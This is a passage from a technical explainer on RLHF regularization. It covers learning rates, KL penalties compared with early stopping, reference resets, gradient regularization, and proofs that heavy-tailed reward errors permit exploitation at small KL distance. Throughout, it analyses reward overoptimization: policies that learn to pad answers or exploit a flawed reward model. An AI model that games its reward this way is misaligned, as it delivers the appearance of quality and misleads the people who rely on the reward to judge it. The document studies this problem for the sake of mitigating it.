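In a separate comparison, training the 1.3-billion-parameter model beyond 256,000 episodes didn't help, so longer training brought little benefit to offset that drop. The longer run used each of the 31,000 prompts about sixteen times, and Ouyang and colleagues left open whether more prompts or a larger model would change the result. These are 2022 models, and a drop on two tests is weak evidence of how fast a current model would lose its skills.

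### Training without a reference policy

If clipping and a low learning rate were enough to restrain a policy, engineers could do without the reference policy altogether. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tried this. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its responses varied. With c for the weight on the bonus and |y| for the number of tokens in the response, the reward is

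r(x, y) − (c/|y|)·log π(y | x)

The less probable the policy finds its own response, the larger the bonus.

The experiments trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models, to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o-mini compared their summaries with reference summaries. Training used RLOO with PPO's clipping. RLOO has no value model and compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The comparison runs used an ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.05 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

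| Parameters | KL penalty, rate of 1 millionth | Entropy bonus, 1 millionth | Entropy bonus, 0.1 millionths | Entropy bonus, 0.05 millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Stable | Overoptimized quickly | Stable | Not tried |
| 2.8 billion | Stable | Overoptimized quickly | Overoptimized | Overoptimized |
| 6.9 billion | Stable | Overoptimized quickly | Stable | Not tried |

For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, none of the six weights on the bonus produced summaries that beat the supervised model's, even at a learning rate twenty times lower than the one that worked with a KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün then tightened the clipping for this model from 0.2 to 0.0001. In principle, this lets a token's probability change by only a hundredth of a percent per batch before the token stops contributing to the gradient. The KL divergence between successive policies still grew during training,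 and the policy still overoptimized.

Clipping removes a token's contribution to the gradient only after its ratio ρ has passed the limit. At the first update on a batch, the current policy is still the one that wrote the responses, so ρ is exactly 1 for every token and nothing is clipped, however tight the limit. The learning rate alone determines the size of that update. The settings in this experiment imply about sixteen updates per batch, so very tight clipping would suppress most of them but never the first. This probably explains part of the failure. Çağatan and Akgün emphasize another part: a KL penalty pulls the policy back more strongly as it moves away from the reference, but an entropy bonus does not. The bonus can even move the policy further away by rewarding responses more as they become less probable.

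The unpenalized runs both removed the reference policy and added the bonus, so comparing them with the penalized runs can't separate the effects of the two changes. When the sign of the bonus was reversed so that it discouraged variety, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably at a learning rate of one millionth with a bonus weight c of 0.05 or 0.1, still without a reference policy. This suggests that the bonus caused at least some of the instability at that size. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve stably at any weight, even with the sign reversed.

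KL distance was also a less reliable guide than in Gao's runs. In the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was badly overoptimized at KL distances where the other two were not. Some of this may be chance, since each configuration ran with only one random seed and it would be odd for a middle-sized model to be the most prone to overoptimization.

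The most useful result for the learning rate comes from the smallest model. At a learning rate of 1e-7, it improved on the supervised model about as much without the bonus as with it. The run without the bonus also had no reference policy, so it apparently did well because the policy moved slowly. However, the runs lasted only about one pass over the data. If a learning rate ten times lower simply moves the policy ten times more slowly, this run moved it only as far as a run at 1e-6 does in its first tenth. The run may have ended before the policy had moved far enough for problems to appear.

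### Does a lower learning rate only delay the same path?

In the formula for gold reward over time, the learning rate enters through s, the distance covered per step. If the learning rate affects only s, halving it doubles the number of steps to the peak and leaves the peak's height unchanged. Lowering the rate would then have the same effect as stopping earlier but take more compute. Alternatively, a lower rate might produce a different policy, one that has learned as much with less damage.

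The clearest tests come from supervised fine-tuning, where researchers can train models at different learning rates to the same loss on new data, then compare how much each has forgotten. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained small models of 6 million parameters on English text to a fixed loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. At the same Spanish loss, models trained at lower rates had forgotten less English, but this benefit shrank as the rate fell. At low enough rates, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps needed to reach the target loss was constant, and lowering the rate further only made training longer without reducing forgetting.

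Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why both can be true in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They pretrained small models on sentences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped writing sentences that used the omitted rules. But they could still interpret those rules in a text and use them to predict what came next, and they lost that ability only after far more training.

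Across learning rates of 3e-5, 1e-4 and 3e-4, the number of steps before the models stopped using the deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate. The number of steps before the underlying knowledge decayed was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. This would be expected if the new data push the model's behaviour steadily in one direction, so that the behaviour changes with the rate multiplied by the number of steps, while the old knowledge decays through random changes to the weights caused by differences between batches, whose effect grows with the square of the rate multiplied by the number of steps.

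If the learning rate were cut to a tenth and training ran for ten times as many steps, the model's behaviour would change by the same amount as before. But the old knowledge would last a hundred times as many steps, so the run would take up only a tenth as large a share of the time before that knowledge decays. Luo and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by changing the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already improbable enough. This removed most of the steady push, but the old knowledge decayed on the same schedule.

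A test with real languages gave a similar pattern. A model pretrained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone, stopped writing French long before step 100, but its understanding of French text began to fail only after step 100. When the researchers put French back into the training before then, the model recovered it immediately, but relearning was much harder later on. InstructGPT's drop in French translation could mean that the model had lost the skill or had merely stopped using it, and a benchmark score can't show which. This matters because an unused skill should be much easier to restore.

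Marek's results fit this explanation. Some forgetting comes from the average effect of training on the new data, and it occurs at any learning rate. The rest comes from random noise in the updates, which a lower learning rate reduces. Once that noise is negligible, lowering the rate further does not reduce forgetting.

A theoretical bound in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) is less informative on this question. It limits the forgetting in each step to an amount proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. Halving the rate and doubling the steps leaves the sum of these limits unchanged, as long as the loss follows the same course. The bound is more useful for choosing a learning rate schedule. It suggests a low rate early on, while the loss is high, and a higher one as training converges, which is the opposite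 of the usual schedule.

The evidence for reinforcement learning is thinner. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), on a model that reasons about images, compares learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. The higher rate raised the reward faster at first but could later lead to collapse, with falling reward and little variety in the responses. In a later stage, when the team kept the higher rate after the policy had settled, the responses suddenly became much more random instead of less varied. This suggests that too high a rate changes the course of training as well as its speed, but the comparison tracks training reward and variety, neither of which measures true quality.

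Çağatan and Akgün also tried SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy, on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. It overoptimized at a learning rate of 1e-6 regardless of the other settings, but its summaries did much better at 2e-7, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. As with their other runs, the lower rate may have helped only by keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

Training length can also change the trade-off between KL distance and gold reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a better trade-off when a method that periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one trains for more steps before each replacement. The paper's explanation is that even after the reward model's score stops rising, the policy keeps settling into a flatter region, where small changes to the weights matter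 less and the reward model is more accurate. A KL penalty holds the policy near the reference during those extra steps, so the result doesn't carry over to Gao's unpenalized runs, where every extra step took the policy further away.

If the account from supervised fine-tuning also holds for RLHF, a lower learning rate should help more with the alignment tax than with overoptimization. Some of the tax may come from random noise in the updates, and RLHF updates are probably quite noisy because each depends on a small sample of the policy's own responses. The reward model's errors, by contrast, push the policy in the same direction batch after batch. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, a policy trained at a lower learning rate should still learn to pad its answers, only later.

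That prediction needs a direct test that trains policies at several learning rates and compares their gold rewards at equal KL distance. Ouyang's team reported human ratings for its scan, but plotted them against learning rate rather than KL distance. Gao's team measured gold reward against KL distance but mostly kept PPO's default settings, and warned that other settings might produce different trends.

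## Why does a KL penalty behave like early stopping?

Gao and colleagues compared different values of the KL coefficient β at equal KL distance. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several values of β, and tracked the KL distance, the proxy reward and the gold reward.

In every run the KL distance rose more or less steadily at first, then levelled off with stronger penalties and kept rising with weaker ones. When the researchers plotted gold reward against KL distance, the curves for the different values of β coincided. A penalized run followed the same curve as an unpenalized one but stopped partway along it, so the researchers described the penalty's effect on gold reward as "akin to early stopping".

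At any given KL distance, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized run but no higher gold reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. The mathematics of the penalty explains the levelling off well, but it explains the gold reward less well.

### Where a penalized run comes to rest

Without a penalty, the policy that maximizes the proxy reward always gives the single highest-scoring response to a prompt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would happen even with a perfect reward model, so the loss of variety is a separate problem from errors in the reward.

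With a penalty, the best policy is the one on which DPO is built:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum keeps the reference policy's probabilities and tilts them towards high scores. Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/β), so a smaller β means a steeper tilt.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the penalized objective gives

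E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on the policy being trained, and the last KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. Maximizing the penalized reward therefore means moving the policy towards a fixed target, π*.

Suppose the plain and padded sentences for the serendipity prompt each have a probability of 0.5 under the reference policy, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, the target policy favours the padded sentence by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. The padded sentence then has a probability of 0.88, and the KL distance from the reference policy is 0.33 nats. At that point, the padded sentence's reward after the penalty is 1 − 0.5 × ln(0.88/0.5), or 0.72, and the plain one's is 0 − 0.5 × ln(0.12/0.5), which is also 0.72. Since both rewards equal the average, PPO stops changing the sentences' probabilities.

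With β at 0.02, InstructGPT's value, the odds at the target would be e⁵⁰ to 1, and the plain sentence would almost never appear. Müller and Cayci (2024) prove in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that the reward lost to the penalty shrinks exponentially as 1/β grows. In the example, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.12 points when β is 0.5, 0.02 points when it is 0.25, and 0.00005 points when it is 0.1. A weak penalty therefore has almost the same optimum as no penalty, at least when there are few possible responses and their scores clearly differ.

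Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. The reference policy is the prior belief about which responses are good, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward model, and π* is the updated belief. With a small β, the reward model's scores count as strong evidence. They value this reading partly because it separates choosing a target from reaching it. Choosing β sets the target. An engineer who stops early ends the run before it reaches its target, which is possible with or without a penalty.

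### How far away the target lies

A bell curve gives a simple estimate of the distance. Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying this curve by exp(r/β) and rescaling it shifts it upwards by 1/β and leaves its shape unchanged. The KL divergence between two such curves is half the square of the shift, so the optimum lies at

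KL = 1/(2β²)

With β at 0.25, the policy stops changing at a KL distance of 8 nats, after the average score has risen by 4 standard deviations. With β at 0.02, it would not stop until the average had risen by 50 standard deviations, at a KL distance of 1,250 nats.

The second figure is unrealistic, because no reward model gives scores 50 standard deviations above average. The distance also has a ceiling. A policy that always gives the top-scoring response to a prompt has a KL distance equal to minus the logarithm of that response's reference probability. If the response has 100 tokens and each had a 10% chance under the reference policy, the ceiling is 230 nats, and no value of β has an optimum further away. Still, the bell curve shows that at β = 0.02 the optimum may lie well beyond any distance at which an engineer would want to stop.

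The distance also depends on the scale of the reward. If the scores have standard deviation σ, the distance is σ²/(2β²), so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β and quadruples the distance. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because Z absorbs it. A value of β from one project is therefore a poor guide for another unless their reward models produce a similar spread of scores. The spread also differs between prompts. With β at 0.25, the optimum would be at 32 nats for a prompt with a standard deviation of 2 and at 2 nats for one with a standard deviation of 0.5. Engineers usually monitor only the average distance across prompts, which hides this variation.

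The summarization policies of Stiennon and colleagues offer a rough check. The formula implies that halving β should quadruple the KL distance, and in their runs it multiplied the distance by five. To fit the formula, their three policies would need standard deviations of 0.28, 0.30 and 0.31, which are close enough to suggest that the bell curve is a fair approximation at these distances. This assumes that all three runs had settled before they ended.

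In the bell-curve case, the gain in proxy reward is 1/β, which equals √(2·KL), so it grows with the square root of the KL distance. Researchers at Anthropic had observed this square-root pattern during RLHF, and Korbak and colleagues had listed it among the facts that their Bayesian account did not yet explain. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, later proved that no policy, however it was trained, can gain more than σ√(2·KL), as long as very high scores are no more common under the reference policy than a bell curve with standard deviation σ would allow. The tilted policy in the example achieves exactly this maximum.

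A fixed KL budget leads to the same family of policies. Mroueh notes that the policy with the highest reward within a given KL distance is again the reference policy tilted by the reward, and the budget sets the strength of the tilt. In the bell-curve case, a budget of 8 nats gives the same policy as a penalty with β at 0.25. So at each KL distance, the policy with the highest proxy reward is one that some value of β would produce.

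### The same path, at a different speed

A run with a KL penalty ends at the target policy, while stopping an unpenalized run early gives a policy from partway through training. In an idealized form of training, the unpenalized run passes through exactly the policies that the penalty would produce at different strengths.

Suppose that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, that it takes very small steps, and that each step changes the logarithm of a response's probability in proportion to how far its reward lies above the average. Without a penalty, these changes simply accumulate. After time t, measured in suitable units of learning rate times steps, the policy is

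π₀(y | x) · exp( t · r(x, y) ) / Z

which is the penalized optimum for β = 1/t. Stopping an unpenalized run at time 4 gives the same policy as running a penalized one with β at 0.25 until it settles. Müller and Cayci prove this correspondence for a much broader class of problems, in which an agent takes many actions in sequence, provided that there are finitely many states and actions and that training follows a continuous version of the natural policy gradient, a method that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its weights.

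Adding the penalty to this idealized run changes its speed but not its path. Call the strength of the tilt w, so that the policy is π₀·exp(w·r)/Z. The reward after the penalty is then r − βw·r plus a constant, or (1 − βw)·r plus a constant. The policy still moves in the direction of r, but with less force the further it has gone, and at w = 1/β no force remains. The tilt after time t is

w = (1 − exp(−βt)) / β

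instead of w = t. With normally distributed rewards and a standard deviation of 1, the KL distance is w²/2. Without a penalty it is t²/2, which matches the roughly quadratic growth that Gao's team saw in unpenalized runs.

The following table applies these formulas to the example run from the section on training length. Without a penalty, that run covers 5 nats in its first 100 steps.

| Steps | KL with no penalty (nats) | KL with β = 0.02 | KL with β = 0.25 |
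|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 20 | 18 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 125 | 92 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 275 | 8.0 |
| 5,000 | 12,500 | 1,146 | 8.0 |

With β at 0.25, the run has almost settled by step 500, and another 500 steps hardly change it. With β at 0.02, the run has covered only 92 of its 1,250 nats by step 500. It passes 20 nats, where the gold reward peaks in the earlier illustration, shortly after step 200. If this run ends at step 500, the number of steps affects the final policy far more than the penalty does, though an engineer may believe the penalty determined it. InstructGPT trained for about 500 batches with β at 0.02. Its reward scale and speed were certainly different from those in the table, so the comparison shows only that a run of that kind could end long before the penalty stops it.

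The table also shows that relying on the penalty to stop a run takes more steps. The penalized run slows down as it nears its resting point, so it needs about three times as many steps to reach 95% of its final d as an unpenalized run needs to cover the same distance. However, its final position depends much less on when the engineer ends the run.

### More proxy reward for the same gold reward

If PPO followed this ideal path, two runs at the same KL distance would produce the same policy and earn the same proxy reward. In Gao's experiment, the penalized policies earned more proxy reward than the unpenalized ones at the same KL distance, so the policies must have differed. The overlap in their gold reward therefore needs another explanation.

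Random drift in the policy can explain part of the difference in proxy reward. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways that increase KL distance without affecting either reward. For example, noise from training on small batches might make a policy drift towards writing "large" instead of "big". Suppose that an unpenalized policy has moved 8 nats, of which 3.5 are drift. The remaining 4.5 nats can raise proxy reward by at most √(2 × 4.5), or 3 standard deviations, while a policy that used all 8 nats to raise the reward could gain 4. A KL penalty discourages useless drift, so a penalized run should get closer to 4.

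But a policy that earns more proxy reward at the same KL distance should also earn more gold reward, unless all of the additional proxy reward comes from exploiting the reward model. A reader raised a version of this problem when Gao posted a summary of the paper online. The reader had expected early stopping and a penalty to differ, and was surprised that they produced different policies that the gold reward model scored equally. The reader also argued that this could not hold in general, because a proxy model that is large enough and has enough data will agree closely with the gold model, and then anything that raises the proxy reward at a given KL distance must raise the gold reward too.

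Gao and colleagues had no firm answer. The reply in the discussion was a guess that runs with a stronger penalty take many more steps to reach the same KL distance and that "those extra steps do something weird". The extra proxy reward might come entirely from further exploitation of the reward model during those steps, in which case it would vanish once the reward model was good enough. That would also answer the reader's objection, because the penalized and unpenalized curves would then coincide for the proxy as well. Nobody in the discussion had tested the guess, though the slowdown in the table above shows why a penalized run needs more steps.

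On the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety research, another reader asked Gao whether the researchers had quantified the equivalence. Gao replied that they had only observed that the gold curves overlap, so early stopping alone could reach any point on the frontier. The reader also asked how far an early-stopped policy is from a penalized one when both are the same distance from the reference policy, which would show whether the two had learned similar things. The researchers hadn't measured that. Two policies can both be 8 nats from the reference policy and still be very far from each other.

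In this experiment, policies at the same KL distance had the same gold reward. This does not imply that they had the same proxy reward, variety of responses or skills on other tasks. The experiment offers no evidence about the alignment tax because Gao's team did not run the benchmarks that would measure it.

Gao and colleagues also warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. When asked for details, they said they had some evidence of other settings that did not lead to the same behaviour, but had also seen the behaviour in other environments. They were less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper. The warning remains in the version they published at a conference in 2023.

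*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an essay on the safety of models trained to predict text, makes the broader claim that explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping at a chosen KL distance. That may be true, but Gao's experiment supports it only for one size of policy and one size of reward model, both from the GPT-3 family, with mostly default PPO settings.

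Gao's team relied on this equivalence when it tried to explain why a larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. If RLHF is a Bayesian update, a larger policy may simply be a better prior, since it models the human demonstrations more accurately while the evidence from the reward model stays the same. Korbak's argument applies to training with a KL penalty, though, and these policies had none. Gao's team justified using the argument anyway because a KL penalty and early stopping were equivalent in their setting. Since only the gold rewards matched, the Bayesian explanation is plausible but not established.

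### Moving along the frontier and shifting it

In Gao's formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·log d), the constants a and b describe the gold–KL frontier, and d describes how far along it a policy has gone. Gao's experiment suggests that β changes the final value of d but not a or b.

The next table combines the bell-curve estimate of the resting distance with the earlier illustrative frontier, where a = 1 and b = 0.4.

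| β | KL distance at rest (nats) | Gold reward at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.22 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 1.65 |
| 0.16 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 1.54 |
| 0.07 | 102 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 200 | −0.84 |

The gold reward is highest with β near 0.16. A coefficient of 0.05 doesn't prevent overoptimization, because the run settles only after the gold reward has peaked and fallen below its starting value. Setting β too low is worse than setting it too high. Because the d at which a run settles is proportional to 1/β, a coefficient 2.7 times too small loses the whole gain, while one 2.7 times too large keeps about 74% of it. The true frontier is unknown before training, so it is safer to err toward a penalty that is somewhat too strong.

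If β only moves a policy along the frontier, tuning β yields no more gold reward than stopping an unpenalized run at the right moment. Early stopping also takes less compute to tune, because a single run can save checkpoints at many KL distances, while each new value of β requires a new run. But an engineer needs some measure of gold reward to choose among those checkpoints.

Raising the frontier requires changing how gold reward relates to KL distance, as larger reward models did in Gao's experiments by lowering b. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same distinction. A KL penalty confines the policy to a smaller region around the reference policy, but the policy still maximizes a faulty reward within that region. The paper calls the penalty a last-resort hedge and argues for correcting the reward itself.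 Its argument is theoretical so far, and it doesn't establish how much a correction would help in a given run.

Distance from the reference policy is also an imprecise guide to where a reward model fails. A response may be improbable under the reference policy yet resemble the reward model's training data, or be fairly probable and resemble none of it. A distance limit strict enough to exclude all unfamiliar responses also excludes many familiar ones. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a method that directly estimates which responses are familiar to the reward model and keeps the policy within that set. When compared with KL penalties of several strengths, the method let the policy move further without overoptimizing, whereas gold reward under the penalties rose consistently only at short KL distances.

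This fits Gao's account, in which no choice of β lets a policy move safely past the peak. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports contrary evidence that lowering β in stages during training did notably better than keeping it fixed.

### A later sweep that measured only the proxy

In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) varied the KL coefficient for PPO and for their new algorithm, KLQ. KLQ trains the model to predict the reward that will follow each possible token, then uses the tilting formula to turn those predictions into a policy, whereas PPO adjusts the policy according to which tokens did better than expected. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation, with 75,000 episodes per run.

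For each run, Brown and colleagues plotted the reward model's score on new prompts against the final KL distance. PPO and KLQ produced very similar curves on both tasks. The curves did not rise smoothly, even after statistical smoothing. The researchers attribute most of the irregularities to noise in training, and they could not do many repeated runs.

The sweep resembles Gao's experiment, but it plots proxy reward against KL distance. Without a gold reward model, it can't show whether quality depends only on KL distance. Each run also contributes a single point, from the end of training, and the learning rate fell linearly over the run. The policy may have stopped changing in some runs because the penalty had balanced the reward, and in others because the learning rate had become too small. Comparing a penalty with early stopping would also require intermediate checkpoints from an unpenalized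 run.

At each value of the penalty coefficient, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare the quality of PPO's and KLQ's responses on 32 prompts per task, showing it each pair in both orders. It preferred KLQ's responses at every value, but with so few prompts, the margins of error are wide. It never compared responses from different coefficients, so we can't tell from these results which penalty strength is best. The results do suggest that two algorithms can reach similar proxy rewards at similar KL distances and still differ in quality. Gao's team had advised against using KL distance to compare different algorithms because they had seen PPO use much more of it than best-of-n. For the same reason, a KL distance that is a good stopping point for PPO may be a poor one for KLQ.

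## When does a KL penalty do more than early stopping, and when less?

A KL penalty does more than early stopping if it gives a higher gold reward at the same KL distance or preserves more skills at the same gold reward. A higher peak gold reward is enough to show the first, because penalized and unpenalized runs would have the same peak if they followed the same gold–KL curve, as they did in Gao's experiment.

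OpenAI's sweep of β for InstructGPT doesn't meet this test, although the penalty clearly affected the results. OpenAI trained policies with different values of β, all with pretraining text mixed in, and labelers rated their answers. Ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2.

With β at 2 the policy could hardly move. If the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the bell-curve estimate has that policy settling at an eighth of a nat. The poor result at zero is harder to interpret. If every run had the default length of 256,000 episodes, the unpenalized policy may have gone past its peak. In the idealized run from the previous section, 500 steps take an unpenalized policy to 125 nats and a policy with β at 0.02 to 92 nats. The difference in distance is modest, but on the illustrative curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4 the gold reward is 0.38 at 125 nats and 0.92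 at 92. A small penalty can therefore look very valuable when all runs in a sweep have the same length, even if stopping sooner would have done as well. Labelers would have had to rate earlier checkpoints of the unpenalized run to show whether the penalty did more than early stopping would have.

### Early stopping with and without a penalty

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contains a fairer comparison, on newer models. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for simulating RLHF. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preference labels and later judged the policies' answers against reference answers. The researchers stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, whether or not it had a penalty.

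The table gives the final win rates in percent. Reference resets and gradient regularization are alternatives to a fixed penalty, described below.

| Parameters | Before RL | No penalty | Fixed KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

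The penalized policies beat the unpenalized ones by 4 to 9 percentage points. Early stopping alone did not close that gap, so the penalty apparently did more than early stopping here.

The result has some weaknesses. The researchers tried five values of β for the two smaller models and two for the largest, and reported the best, while the unpenalized runs had no β to tune. The best of several noisy runs will look somewhat better than a single run even if β has no effect. GPT-4.1 Nano also provided both the labels and the final evaluation.

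The disagreement with Gao's result may come from the training algorithm. This team used a version of GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. They made only one update per batch, and PPO's clipping has no effect on the first update. Gao's unpenalized runs still had clipping to slow them down, and an explicit penalty may add less when something else already restrains the policy. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

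### Moving the reference during training

A fixed reference policy constrains the trained policy more as training goes on, because useful changes count towards the KL distance along with harmful ones. Reference resets, described earlier, periodically replace the reference policy, so the penalty restrains only the changes made since the last reset.

On paper this is just a weaker penalty. If each round runs until it settles, the first ends at π₀·exp(r/β), rescaled. The second round starts from there and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the policy is

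π₀(y | x) · exp( k · r(x, y)/β ) / Z

which is also the optimum for a single run with a coefficient of β/k and the original reference. Six rounds with β at 0.3 should therefore end where one long run with β at 0.05 does.

To test this, the researchers trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries for training the proxy, and later compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Each round lasted 200 steps because 400-step rounds cost too much. The win rates, in percent, were:

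| Model | Before RL | Fixed β | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

The smaller Pythia model did better with resets than the larger one did with a fixed penalty. On a plot of the smaller model's gold reward against KL distance from the starting policy, resets gave a higher gold reward than any fixed β the researchers tried, so a badly chosen β doesn't explain the advantage. Resets shifted the gold–KL frontier, which Gao's team never saw a penalty do.

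A weaker penalty did not explain the gain either. After 1,200 steps, a policy trained with resets at β = 0.3 and one trained against a fixed reference at β = 0.06 had similar proxy rewards, as the formula predicts, but the policy with resets had a much higher gold reward. The staged reduction of β mentioned earlier also did worse than resets. It kept the original reference and divided β by the round number, so each round had the same theoretical target as the corresponding round with resets.

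So two training procedures with the same optimum and similar proxy rewards produced policies of different quality. The optimum alone can't explain the difference, because the runs may not have reached it. The paper suggests that a reset penalty keeps the policy close to the good region it found in the previous round, while a decaying β only weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

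### Why flat regions might help

On their account, the region is good because it is flat. After each reset, the reward rises quickly, and the gradient, the computed change to the weights that would raise the score fastest, becomes small only once the reward levels off. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the researchers measured flatness by adding 32 random disturbances to the weights at each checkpoint and recording the largest drop in proxy reward. They also had the gold model label the policy's latest responses to check how well the proxy still predicted the gold model's choices. As the gradient shrank within a round, the policy became less sensitive to disturbances and the proxy's predictions improved.

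Their theoretical argument is that if a policy's proxy score barely changes when its weights change slightly, near-identical responses should also have similar proxy scores, because small changes to the weights produce small changes in the responses. If true quality also varies gradually between similar responses, then a reward model that gives two near-identical responses very different scores must be wrong about them.

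The paper turns the last step into a bound. Suppose that near-identical responses differ in true quality by at most m points, and that for a share P of the pairs a policy produces, the responses are near-identical but the proxy scores differ by more than K points, where K is larger than m. The reward model's loss on that policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2 · ( σ(K) − σ(m) )² · P

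with σ for the logistic function. If m is 0.2, K is 2 and P is a tenth, the excess is at least 0.022. Steering the policy away from such pairs lowers this part of the error without any change to the reward model.

The proof assumes that responses vary continuously, as a robot arm's position does, but text is discrete. The argument also covers only errors that change abruptly. A reward model that slightly overrates every extra sentence has a smooth error, and a policy could settle in a flat region of padded answers. The researchers acknowledge that their approach might favour flat but wrong regions, though they didn't observe this in their experiments.

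The results on AlpacaFarm are also less favourable to resets. A fixed penalty did slightly better than resets for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and clearly better for the largest. In three repetitions of the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including the supervised training and the reward model, resets won 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4% of comparisons, against 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% for a fixed penalty. Resets were ahead only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. They work better with long rounds, and these runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and ended early, which may have reduced their benefit.

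Gradient regularization drops the KL penalty and steers training directly toward flat regions. Each update computes the gradient at the current weights and again at slightly shifted ones, then uses the difference to add a weight change that should make the gradient smaller. This method had the highest win rate at every model size on AlpacaFarm. But in single runs on Reddit summaries with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its best win rate was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty, so the advantage may depend on the task.

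Lambert observes that new regularization methods often appear in one paper and disappear by the next model in the same line of research, while the KL penalty remains in use. We don't yet know whether resets and gradient regularization will last longer than those methods.

### When rare responses have enormous scores

A KL penalty and early stopping at a chosen KL distance rest on the same assumption, that a policy close to the reference policy can't exploit the reward model much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance, with no gain in true quality.

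A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Bell curves are light-tailed, since values ten standard deviations from the average practically never occur. Investment returns are heavy-tailed, and a single extreme day can outweigh years of ordinary ones.

The proof builds the policy explicitly. Pick a large score t, and let q be the small probability that a response from the reference policy scores above t. The new policy raises that probability to c/t for some constant c, and otherwise keeps the relative probabilities of all responses as they were. Since these responses score at least t and appear with probability c/t, they add at least c to the average proxy reward. The KL distance is at most about

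(c/t) · log(1/q)

When the tail is heavy, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the product shrinks towards zero as t increases, while the gain in proxy reward stays at c or more.

For example, suppose a faulty response has a proxy reward of t. The reference policy produces it with probability 1/t³, and the new policy produces it with probability 10/t. Ordinary responses score around zero, so the average proxy reward rises by about 10 points in every row of the table.

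| Score of the faulty response | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the new policy | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a quintillion | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

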